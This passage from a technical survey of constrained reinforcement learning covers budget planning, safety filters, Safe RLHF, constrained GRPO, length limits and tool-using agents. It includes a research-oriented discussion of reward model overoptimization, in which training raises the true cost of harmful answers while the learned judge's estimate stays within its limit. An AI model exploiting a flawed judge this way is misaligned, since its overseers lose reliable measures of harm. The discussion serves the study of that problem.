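|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a battery | Cantelli | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
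| | Worst-case CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| Point robot, goal | Cantelli | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | Worst-case CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| Icy lake | Cantelli | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | Worst-case CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |

Only the Cantelli version was reliable in all three tasks, but its rewards were low. For the point robot, the worst-case version was equally reliable and its rewards were 60% higher. In the first two tasks, every seed failed the Cantelli constraint, with the average cost typically 6.1 or 5.0 standard deviations below the limit instead of the required 7. Even so, the violation rate was well under 2% in most runs. Assuming a normal distribution would have been worse, since it would have put the ant's violation rate at about one in a billion.

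The method also has a worst-case bound for each update, but the bound has the same form as CPO's and doesn't cover the undiscounted costs in these experiments. A more serious restriction for invalid states is that estimates are stable only if the share of episodes with any cost is larger than ε. Battery use easily meets this condition, but an agent that has learned to avoid invalid states may not.

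### Planning around the remaining budget

To keep within a limit in every episode, the agent must know how much cost it has already incurred in the current one. Suppose a robot makes five deliveries per shift. The short route earns 10 and the long one 6, as before, but crossing the wax now leaves a mark only half the time. The owner tolerates at most one mark in any shift.

A robot that doesn't keep track of the marks can cross only once per shift, because two crossings might leave two marks. It earns 34. A robot that adds the remaining budget to its state can cross until it leaves a mark and take the long route from then on. We can calculate the value of each situation by working backwards from the last delivery.

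| Deliveries left | Best return with budget 1 | Best return with budget 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 | 25 | 18 |
| 4 | 31.5 | 24 |
| 5 | 37.75 | 30 |

For example, with two deliveries left and a budget of 1, the robot earns 10 for crossing, then 10 more if it left no mark or 6 more if it did, for an average of 18. If the short route on the last delivery were worth 30 instead of 10, the same calculation would lead the robot to save its budget by taking the long route on the first four deliveries.

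Under a limit of one mark on average, the robot could cross exactly twice per shift and earn 38, only 0.25 more, but it would leave two marks in a quarter of shifts. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example, in which going left earns 1 and does 1 unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. If damage can't exceed 5 units in any episode, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If the limit of 5 applies only to the average, the best policy that ignores past damage goes left with probability 5/6 at each step, and exceeds 5 units in about a third of episodes.

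The budget for the next step is the current budget minus the cost just incurred. If costs are discounted, the agent also has to divide the result by γ.

In large problems, the agent can learn to respect the budget from penalties. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds the cost so far to the state and penalises every episode that exceeds the budget. A constant penalty per such episode corresponds to a limit on the probability of exceeding the budget, a penalty proportional to the excess corresponds to a limit on the average excess, and an infinite penalty rules out exceeding the budget altogether. But as with fixed weights, the designer can't tell from the penalty's weight what the resulting probability will be. The paper gives a weight that is always large enough, but for the five-delivery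 robot and a 2% risk it is about 613, when 8 would be enough. Calculating it also requires the best return under the strict limit, which is what the designer was trying to find.

### How hard these limits are to solve

The robot's problem is easy because its budget can only be 1 or 0. If costs can take many values, the number of possible running totals can double with every step. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows that the problem is then as hard as packing a knapsack, where each item has a value and a weight and the total weight must stay under a limit. Each step offers an item, with the reward as its value and the cost as its weight. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that respects them all is NP-hard.

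The best return can also jump when the limit changes slightly. Lowering the robot's budget from 1 to 0.99 reduces its return from 37.75 to 30, because a single mark would then exceed the budget. Linear programming therefore doesn't work here. However, the agent never needs to randomise. For every randomised policy, there is a deterministic policy that tracks the cost so far and achieves at least as high a return at no greater cost, so the accountability objection to randomising doesn't arise.

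The 2023 paper makes the problem tractable by rounding each cost down to a multiple of a small unit, which leaves far fewer totals to consider. The resulting policy has at least as high a return as the best policy within the budget, but it may exceed the budget by a chosen amount. If that is unacceptable, the designer can plan with a smaller budget, though the return may be much lower. In tests on knapsack-like problems, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the approximation handled 100 steps in two seconds with a tolerance of 10%.

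McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to limits on the probability of a costly episode, which had no known efficient approximation despite more than a decade of work. His algorithm divides the budget among the possible next states, rounding as it does so. It can also handle several limits of different kinds at once, as long as the number of limits is fixed and the designer accepts a small excess over each. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more in general.

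These results are mostly about planning and don't make learning safe. The 2023 paper lists learning a feasible policy without any violations during training as an open problem.

### Removing actions, ending episodes and correcting actions

Instead of relying on the agent to learn from costs, a designer can intervene directly.

| Means | What the designer must know beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
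| Cost signal | How to recognise a violation | The agent learns from violations |
| Removing actions | Which states each action can lead to | A missing transition leaves a harmful action available |
| Ending the episode | How to recognise a violation and reset the agent | The violation has already happened |
| Correcting the action | How an action affects the risk | The corrected action may be a poor one |

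**Removing actions.** Forbidding only the last step onto the floor isn't enough. A robot that turns right into a narrow aisle may be unable to turn back, so the designer has to remove the right turn. Castellano and colleagues calculate which actions to remove from the smallest budget k that makes an action safe:

k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)]

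The damage is 1 if the transition can cause any damage and 0 otherwise. The computer starts with k = 0 everywhere and repeats the calculation until nothing changes. The last step in the aisle is the first to get a value of 1, followed by the step before it and finally the right turn. A robot with a budget of 0 must then go left at the junction, although turning right has no immediate cost.

This calculation depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. In a problem with 100 states and five actions, if every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, about 1,600 samples of each action in each state are enough to find them all with 99% confidence. But the samples have to include the harmful actions, so they should come from a simulator.

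**Ending the episode** at a violation is a weaker deterrent than it looks, because the agent keeps the reward it has already earned. Suppose the five-delivery robot's shift ends as soon as it leaves a second mark. On the last delivery it has no later deliveries to lose, so it will cross even with a budget of 0. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* makes the same criticism of methods that terminate episodes when the budget runs out. The designer can fix this by adding a penalty larger than anything the agent could gain from the violation.

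A program can check each action and replace an unsafe one with the nearest safe one. Suppose a robot chooses a speed between 0 and 1, a model predicts a risk of 0.2 + 0.6 × speed, and the threshold is 0.5. The program leaves a proposed speed of 0.3 unchanged and lowers 0.8 to 0.5. The model can come from known dynamics, a hand-made energy function or past experience, and the correction is only as reliable as the model's source. In their 2023 comparison, Zhang and colleagues first train a policy network to propose nearly safe actions, then make up to 20 small adjustments to each proposal to reduce its predicted cost.

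The nearest safe action isn't always the best one. If a robot's policy would drive it straight through a hazard, the nearest correction may leave it stopped at the edge when it should have gone around. In a related approach, a second policy takes over in dangerous states. Zhang and colleagues warn that the two policies can work against each other, with one driving the robot towards the boundary and the other backing it away, so that it gets stuck there.

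### Putting safety and reward into one value

In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Rao, Jayanth and colleagues raise similar objections to safety filters, which override the agent only near the boundary and can make it move jerkily. Their method trains a single policy on a value that combines reward and safety.

The designer supplies a safety margin g(s), which is negative in invalid states and positive elsewhere, such as the distance to the forbidden floor. From this the agent learns a safety value, which is essentially the smallest margin it will have from now on. Leaving out discounting, the joint value of an action is

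min(reward + joint value of the next state, safety value)

An action that leads to an invalid state has a negative safety value, so its joint value is negative however much reward it brings. Among safe actions, the choice should depend on the reward. This works only if the safety margins are large compared with the rewards, so the method multiplies the margins by a constant K.

| Route | Reward | Smallest margin | Joint value, K = 1 | Joint value, K = 10 |
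|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the floor | 10 | −1 | −1 | −10 |
| Close to the edge | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Far around | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

With K = 1, the robot takes the long way around because that route has the larger margin. With K = 10, it takes the best safe route.

Rao and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of states, learning converges to a policy that always stays safe and earns the most reward any safe policy can. The guarantee does not cover training, and the proof assumes that learning has already come close to a safe solution. The guarantee also requires a very large K. If rewards are at most 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and the smallest margin is 0.1, a K of about 1,000 is sufficient. Rao and colleagues warn that such scaling can make training numerically unstable.

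JointSAC approximates the method with neural networks for use on robots. It was tested on 11 simulated tasks in which a second trained policy tried to push the robot into violations, with five seeds and 300 test episodes for each. The table shows reward and cost per episode in four of the tasks.

| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267, cost 0.03 | 1,170, cost 0.00 | 1,074, cost 0.97 |
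| Walker | 2,870, cost 0.00 | 973, cost 0.00 | 3,963, cost 0.25 |
| Half-cheetah with a speed limit | 2,238, cost 0.00 | 1,152, cost 0.00 | 2,296, cost 0.36 |
| Walker with a speed limit | 2,057, cost 0.02 | 576, cost 0.21 | 1,178, cost 1.52 |

JointSAC earned more reward than the safety filter in 10 of the 11 tasks, and its average cost never exceeded 0.03. This is a strong result for a method that starts without a list of safe actions, though four tasks still had some violations. The tasks also suit the method, because a speed limit gives a clear margin at every moment. A margin for "don't damage anything in this room" would be much harder to define.

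### Why learning from costs usually means violating first

An agent that learns about invalid states only from their cost must usually enter some of them before it can avoid them. For example, if two areas of floor look the same to the robot's sensors and only one is forbidden, the robot's data are the same whichever it is until the robot drives on one of them. Until then, any algorithm can only guess which area to avoid.

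*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines safe exploration as requiring every policy during training to be safe, not only the last one. It points out that ending the interaction right before an unsafe state doesn't meet this requirement. By then, failure may already be inevitable, as when a car is heading towards a tree too fast to stop. The agent needs a policy that can keep it safe indefinitely from every state it visits.

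An agent can learn without violating constraints if the designer has the right prior knowledge. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, it is enough to remove the actions that could lead to an invalid state. If a feasible policy is already available, a Lyapunov method can use it as a baseline, at least when the policy's values are exact. An agent can also learn from recorded data without acting, although someone had to collect that data and the finished policy may still be unsafe.

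An agent with less knowledge can work outwards from a region it knows to be safe. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) keeps a set of all the models of the environment that are still plausible. It accepts a plan only if, under every model in the set, the plan satisfies the constraints and returns to the safe region. Each trip rules out some models, so more plans become acceptable. The method can't find safe behaviour that is reachable only through behaviour that might be unsafe. For example, the robot will never discover a dry aisle if the only way there crosses a floor that may be wet.

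Wachi and colleagues list which methods guarantee safety during training and which do so only after convergence. Nearly all the methods that enforce a limit with certainty at every step guarantee safety at both stages. The two methods they list for enforcing a strict budget over the whole episode, one of which is *Saute RL*, guarantee it only after convergence. Including the remaining budget in the state helps an agent that knows what its actions cost, but it gives no information about the cost of an action the agent has never tried.

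### When early costs stop exploration

An agent can also become too cautious. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a grid world where an agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water, which ends the episode with a penalty. After some early penalties, a standard deep Q-network gave low values to all actions, including harmless ones. The agent then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the 100-step limit, so it avoided the water but rarely reached the goal. When its observations also included the distance to the nearest water, it learned which squares were risky, kept exploring and found the goal.

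Real agents seldom receive this distance, so the researchers train a network to predict it. After each episode, they label every state with the number of steps until the next cost, or with a maximum value if no cost followed. The network outputs a probability for each range of distances, and the policy receives these probabilities along with its usual observations. The network trains on data from many past policies, so its predictions depend less on what the current policy does.

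The table compares CPO with and without this addition, averaged over five seeds. The cost rate is the number of costs per 100 training steps.

| Task | Measure | CPO | CPO with safety representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | Return | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| | Drops during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving in traffic | Success rate | 9% | 47% |
| | Total cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 |
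| Point robot, goal | Return | 6.3 | 11.6 |
| | Cost rate | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Point robot, buttons | Return | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| | Cost rate | 1.64 | 1.53 |

Returns improved much more than safety. Drops and driving costs fell by more than a quarter, though the driving result varied a lot between seeds, and the point robots' cost rates fell by only about 7%. In a further test with different sensors, Mani and colleagues report that cost rates fell by 20% with lidar, 27% with depth images and 30% with camera images. The reductions calculated from their own rates are 7%, 13% and 15%; the reported figures match the reduction in the excess over one cost per 100 steps. Return rose most with camera images, from 2.5 to 8.1, which fits the idea that an agent struggles most to learn what is risky when its observations are complex.

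Predicting a distribution over distances helped CPO, and helped more when the network learned from past policies as well as the current one. Giving CPO a single estimate of how likely the current policy is to fail didn't help, probably because its cost critic already contains that information.

The same experiments show a weakness of adding only the remaining budget to the state. *Saute RL* controlled costs best in the two point-robot tasks, where the limit was 10. In driving, where the limit was a single collision, its total cost was 10,170, almost four times CPO's. Mani and colleagues suggest that the budget carries no useful information in such tasks, because it doesn't change until the first violation. Adding their distance prediction lowered the cost to 8,682, still far above CPO's.

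A network trained on the button task also sped up learning on the goal task, even without retraining. It gave a lower final return than one trained on the goal task from scratch, because the hazards are distributed differently, but fine-tuning closed the gap.

The prediction covers only a limited number of steps, so it would classify the robot as safe at the entrance to a long one-way aisle that ends on the forbidden floor, even though the robot can no longer avoid a violation.

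## Fine-tuning language and robot models under a cost limit

A language model has most of the parts of a constrained problem. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the model is the policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible token. The starting distribution μ is the collection of prompts developers train on. If the model can use tools, an action can be a whole tool call, such as ordering a blood test, and the next state includes the result.

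The reward and the cost are usually given once, at the end of the answer. A program can compute some costs exactly, such as the number of tokens or formatting mistakes. No simple program can tell whether an answer is harmful, so developers train a second model on people's judgements to estimate this.

### Learning a cost for text

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to earn high scores from the reward model. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) were the first to combine this with a cost limit, in *Safe RLHF*. They argued that a single comparison mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a complete answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, so an annotator has to decide privately how to weigh the two. Their annotators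 instead ranked each pair once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each answer as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and as unsafe otherwise.

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The cost model C learns in the same way which answer is more harmful, but comparisons alone aren't enough for a limit because they determine only the differences between costs. Adding 10 to every cost would fit the rankings equally well. To fix the zero point, training also uses the safety labels to compare each answer with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe, which has a cost of 0 by definition. The predicted probability that an answer is harmful is then σ(C), which is about 88% for a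 cost of 2 and 5% for a cost of −3.

Ideally, no answer to any prompt would have a cost above 0. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they required only that the average cost stay at or below −m, where m is a safety margin that the designer chooses. They enforced this limit with a multiplier that rises and falls with the violation. They applied the procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model and added the successful prompts to the training set. Human evaluators found the final model significantly more helpful and more harmless than the original.

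Limiting the average cost is a weak requirement here because negative costs can offset positive ones. Nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 8 average −1, although the tenth answer is almost certainly harmful. An indicator cost, equal to 1 when C is above 0 and 0 otherwise, would avoid this.

An indicator doesn't help with the other kind of averaging, which is over prompts. Suppose 2% of training prompts ask for something dangerous and the model complies with half of them. Its violation rate is then 1%, but a user who sends only such prompts gets a harmful answer half the time. Whether a robot meets its limit also depends on where its episodes start, but few robots have users who choose the starting state to cause a violation. Adding successful attacks to the training prompts helps because it gives these cases more weight in the average.

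### When the judge is wrong

A simulator usually records a robot's collisions correctly, but a learned cost model sometimes underestimates the cost of harmful answers. If those answers earn a high reward, training tends to make them more common, and the true cost can rise while the predicted cost stays within the limit.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied the same problem for rewards in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold-standard" model in place of people and trained a second reward model on its labels. Optimising the second model's score too far can lower the gold-standard model's score for the answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes a learned reward as only a proxy for what people prefer.

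A cost limit can also counter reward model overoptimization. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied rewards that combine several models, each scoring a different aspect of the text. Raising each score helps only up to some point. Correlations between the models significantly affect where these points lie, so a threshold found for one model on its own may be wrong for the combination. Moskovitz and colleagues turned the thresholds into constraints, so that the multipliers became adjustable weights on the component scores.

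*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used a version with a single reward model as a baseline. The researchers first trained agents to maximise the score without restraint and plotted the results against a gold model to find the critical point. They then trained a new agent to stay close to the original language model while raising the score to that point. Finding the point this way requires a more accurate model than the one used in training, and a developer may not have one. Moskovitz and colleagues also proposed a method that finds the thresholds during a single run, but it also needs a way to detect when the scores stop being useful.

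More recent work has concentrated on guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on the method of Dai and colleagues but criticizes it for giving no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a conversation as a constrained problem with no fixed end. Its method learns from people's preferences without fitting a reward model, and the paper proves that it converges to the best policy at a polynomial rate.

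Methods of this last kind can estimate how to improve the policy by trying slightly altered versions of it and asking people for feedback. Because people read the answers that these altered versions write, *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy that runs during training, including the altered ones, to meet all the harmlessness limits. It proves that its algorithm achieves this with high probability. The proof covers the limits as the feedback defines them, so it doesn't protect against harmful answers that people fail to recognise.

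### Comparing answers to the same prompt

The methods for robots in earlier sections mostly rely on critics, and training a critic for a large language model takes a lot of computation. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without one. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of each answer is

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

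Training makes an answer more likely if it scores better than the other answers to the same prompt, and less likely if it scores worse. This works well for text because the model can answer the same prompt as many times as needed, whereas someone would have to carry a real robot back to its starting place between attempts.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if one sentence in a 300-token answer is harmful, the update lowers the probability of all 300 tokens. Harmless phrases should regain probability over many answers because they also appear in good ones, but this signal is much cruder than that of a cost critic that singles out the wrong turn at a junction.

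Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, added cost limits to GRPO. They used indicator costs and multipliers that, together with the weight on the reward, add up to 1, as Roy and colleagues had done for game characters. They found that it matters a great deal whether the reward and cost are combined into a single score and then normalised within the group, or normalised separately and then combined.

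Suppose a model writes four answers, the weight on the reward is 0.8 and the multiplier on the cost is 0.2.

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Advantage if combined first | Advantage if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | −0.16 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | −1.41 | −1.0 |
| D | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.6 |

The two methods disagree about A, which is a better answer that breaks the rule, and D, which is a worse answer that keeps it. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the costs one of 0.5. Combining first gives scores of 0.28, 0.48, 0.12 and 0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.128. In terms of the normalised reward and cost, the weights have become

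- reward: 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.128 = 0.62
- cost: 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.128 = 0.78.

The cost now has more influence than the reward, although its multiplier is only a quarter as large. If another prompt produces rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 with the same costs, the weights become 0.97 and 0.24. The effect of a multiplier therefore varies with the prompt, and also with the multiplier's own value, because the standard deviation in the denominator depends on that value. Normalising the signals first gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for both prompts.

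The distortion is greatest when one of the two signals is the same for the whole group. Suppose the multiplier has risen to 0.99, leaving a weight of 0.01 for the reward, and none of the four answers breaks the rule. If the signals are combined first, the scores differ only in the reward term, and normalising stretches these tiny differences to advantages of 1 and −1, as if there were no constraint. Normalising each signal first gives 0.01 and −0.01. Likewise, if all the answers have the same reward and only one breaks the rule, combining first gives a multiplier of 0.01 the same effect as a multiplier of 1.

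However, "distortion" is a slightly unfair description of combining first. In the table, D has a higher combined score than A, so combining first ranks the four answers exactly as the Lagrangian does. Normalising first changes that ranking, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their update doesn't exactly preserve the original objective. Normalising first also penalises rare violations more heavily. A single violation in a group of eight has a normalised cost of 2.65, compared with 1 if half the group breaks the rule. The practical argument for normalising first is that it makes the multiplier's effect more predictable, which matters when an automatic rule is adjusting the multiplier.

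### Results in a grid, on the road and in arithmetic

The first test was a 10-by-10 grid in which a small network had to reach a goal. A fifth of the squares were lava, and the agent also had to keep a battery charged. The limits allowed lava and a low battery in 1% of cases each. When the scores were combined before normalising, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. Normalising the scores before combining them let the rates rise towards their limits and made learning more consistent across five random seeds. In a separate test with fixed weights, a lava weight of 0.01 nearly eliminated lava steps when the scores were combined first. The calculation above predicts this for groups in which every attempt earns the same reward.

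For the driving test, Girgis and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path from images. The reward covered progress and comfort, and three constraints each had a target of 99%. The table gives results on difficult real scenes, except in the last column, which gives the overall score on synthetic scenes that start from a disturbed position.

| Training | No at-fault collision | On the drivable area | Right direction | Overall score | Score from disturbed start |
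|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Normalised first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Normalising first gave the best overall score on the real scenes but missed all three targets. The car left the drivable area in 7.2% of these scenes, about seven times as often as allowed, and in 17% of the synthetic ones. The test scenes were harder than the training scenes, which may explain part of the shortfall. PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a critic, had fewer collisions and did better from a disturbed start, but its car made less progress.

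With combined scores, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the reward's weight fell almost to zero, yet the car kept getting better at making progress and didn't meet the drivable-area target. This is probably because in many scenes, the sampled paths all stayed on the road or all left it. In those scenes the constraint gave no signal, and normalising the scores restored the reward to full strength.

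The last test used grade-school word problems. The reward was for short answers, and correctness was a constraint, along with the right format and an integer result.

| Model size | Combined first | Normalised first | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.0% correct, 247 tokens | 71.2%, 293 tokens | 60.4%, 347 tokens |
| 3 billion | 75.1%, 335 tokens | 80.2%, 350 tokens | 64.2%, 753 tokens |
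| 7 billion | 73.1%, 120 tokens | 88.7%, 257 tokens | 89.1%, 328 tokens |

The problem with combined scores is clearest in the largest model, whose answers became less than half as long while its accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. At this size, the only remaining advantages over PPO-Lagrangian are shorter answers and the computation saved by not training a critic. These models are tiny by late-2026 standards, so the comparison may differ for larger ones.

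### Limiting the length of an answer

*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles of length and correctness. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the constraint is an average length of at most B tokens. Length is an unusually good cost because a program can measure it exactly, so any problem meeting the limit must come from the training method.

The obvious cost for an answer of length L is (L − B)/B, which is zero at the limit and negative below it. This linear cost rewards the model for saying less and less. Suppose B is 1,500 and the multiplier is 0.5. A wrong answer of 100 tokens then scores 0.47, while a correct answer of 3,200 tokens scores only 0.43. Liu and colleagues therefore clipped the cost at zero:

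cost = max((L − B)/B, 0)

The wrong answer now scores 0 and the correct one still scores 0.43. The rule that adjusts the multiplier still uses the plain average length, so short answers can offset long ones. The multiplier also has a ceiling of B/(L_max − B), where L_max is the maximum answer length. If that maximum is 4,000 tokens, the ceiling is 0.6. Below the ceiling, even the longest correct answer scores more than a wrong one.

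With a limit of 1,500 tokens, the clipped cost gave 48.33% accuracy with an average of 2,119 tokens on four mathematics benchmarks, and the linear cost gave 47.37% with 3,281 tokens. The difference in accuracy is small, but with the linear cost, answers collapsed to extremely short, useless text early in training. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues normalise the combined score. When every answer in a group is wrong, a linear cost with any positive multiplier gives the shortest answer the highest score, and normalising scales up that advantage even if the multiplier is small. Their comparison changed only the cost, so it doesn't show how much the normalisation contributed.

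Neither version kept to 1,500 tokens in testing. The same was true of the clipped cost with other limits.

| Limit in training | Average length in testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5,176 | 51.06% |
| 2,000 | 2,462 | 50.28% |
| 1,750 | 2,410 | 49.11% |
| 1,500 | 2,119 | 48.33% |
| 1,000 | 1,643 | 47.05% |

During training, the average answer length stayed close to the limit. The test questions came from other sets, and answers could be up to 32,000 tokens long, compared with 4,000 in training. With the limit set to 1,500, the model used 1,353 tokens on one benchmark and 3,458 on a much harder one. The limit is on the average so that the model can use more tokens on hard questions, but it therefore applies only to a mixture of questions like the one in training.

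In theory, clipping can lower accuracy, because the best policy may need some long answers that the clipped cost penalises and that short ones can no longer offset. Liu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method loses at most B/L_max in accuracy. For a limit of 1,500, this bound is about 37 percentage points, which is too loose to be of much practical use, but the measured losses were far smaller.

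If a device can't handle answers above a certain length, every answer has to stay within the limit. In *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025) give a reward only if the answer is correct and within its token budget. A model that starts with long answers would almost never earn this reward, so it would have little to learn from. They therefore begin with a loose budget for each prompt and tighten it only as far as they can while the model still succeeds at a chosen rate. In one example, a worked solution about a discount at a dog groomer's shrank to "100*.7=70", which is correct but leaves out the reasoning. The strict budget affects only the reward, so the trained model can still write a longer answer.

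### Robot models that practise in a predicted world

Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions. GRPO needs many attempts from the same starting position, and with a real robot arm some would end in a collision. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead runs these attempts in a learned world model, a network that predicts the video that would follow a sequence of actions. A second network assesses from the predicted frames whether the task is succeeding, and a third estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step.

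The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and the limit is 0.2. Averaging over the whole attempt would hide a brief collision among many harmless steps. The method normalises reward and cost separately, following Girgis and colleagues. It still needs examples of failure. For each set of four tasks, the networks learned from 750 simulated attempts with collisions and 750 without.

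In simulated tests with obstacles near the target object, the robot completed the task without a collision in 53.25% of attempts, compared with 45.00% for the best earlier method. When the obstacles were moved into the arm's path, an arrangement not in the training data, the two methods' results were nearly the same, at 49.62% and 49.50%. On real robots, the average was 70% over five tasks, but there were few trials.

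The predicted cost was 0.101, well within its limit. With obstacles near the target, the robot completed the task in 64.5% of attempts, so in at least 11% of all attempts it succeeded but hit something on the way. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that meeting the limit on the predicted cost doesn't establish that the robot meets the original limit. The contact predictor makes some errors, and errors in the predicted video can build up over a long attempt.

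The multiplier also had little time to adapt, because training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. With a step size of 0.05 and a cost 0.1 below the limit, each update lowers the multiplier by only 0.005. Its starting value therefore strongly affected the results. On one task, safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Keeping the multiplier fixed at 0.3 gave 46%, compared with 48% when it could adapt. In a run this short, the designer still chooses a penalty weight by trial and error, much as with a fixed penalty.

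### Agents that act through tools

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns 2,428 real visits to general practitioners into a constrained problem. The agent can ask a question, examine the patient, order a test, make a diagnosis, prescribe treatment or refer the patient to a specialist. Another language model plays the patient, who is sometimes confused or distrustful. The environment removes actions that are out of order, such as treating a patient before making a diagnosis. One cost applies when the agent wrongly refers a patient or wrongly treats one locally, and another covers the price of tests.

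Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters using both ordinary GRPO and the constrained version.

| Training | Correct diagnosis | Missed referrals | Unnecessary referrals | Cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% | $445 |
| GRPO | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% | $438 |
| Constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% | $435 |

The constrained version did better than ordinary GRPO on every measure, but it missed only three fewer referrals out of 201. It still treated 165 patients it should have referred. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, missed 51.2% of referrals without any training on the task, which suggests that the small model's limited judgement was a bigger obstacle than the form of its objective.

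Chen and colleagues capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable. At the cap, the multiplier acts as a fixed penalty, so a high enough reward for diagnosis can outweigh the safety cost indefinitely. They state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee and report the failure rates instead.

Si, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, do get a guarantee, but for a more modest goal. They minimise the cost of an agent's calls to language models, subject to a reliability target. In each round, a small model answers a question, then GPT-4o marks the answer right or wrong and provides a correction. A third, tiny network either accepts the small model's answer, accepts the correction or starts another round, up to four in total. Only this network is trained, using a version of CPO.

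The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that outputs a set of answers instead of one. The agent follows every action whose probability is at or above a threshold. If the network gives 0.5 to the small model's answer, 0.4 to the correction and 0.1 to another round, a threshold of 0.3 produces both answers. Lowering it to 0.05 adds another round and the answers that come out of it. After training, the researchers choose the threshold on 200 fresh questions so that the set is reliable often enough. (Their formula for adjusting the threshold during training appears to have the wrong sign, because it would raise the threshold after a miss and so shrink the set.)

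The method reached 90.2% on questions that require several facts from Wikipedia, against a target of 90%, and spent 6.6 cents on 200 test questions. Ordinary CPO with the same final adjustment reached 90.5% for 7.8 cents. Without the adjustment, CPO gave single answers and spent 4.7 cents, but missed the target at 83.2%.

The target is easier to meet than it sounds because a question also counts as covered if no sequence of actions would have produced the right answer. If a tenth of the questions are too hard for both models, 90% reliability can mean that the right answer is in the set only 80% of the time. The sets contained 2.35 answers on average, so the user still has to pick one. Like the limits on harm and length, the guarantee holds only on average over questions of the same kind as those used to set the threshold.

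## Measuring whether the constraint worked

A training run produces hundreds or thousands of policies, and usually only the last one goes into service. Anyone judging the run needs to know how that policy behaves and how much harm the agent did while learning it. Ray and colleagues recommend recording three numbers:

- The final return is the average sum of rewards per episode under the last policy.
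- The final cost return is the average sum of costs per episode under the last policy.
- The cost rate is the sum of all costs incurred during training, divided by the total number of training steps.

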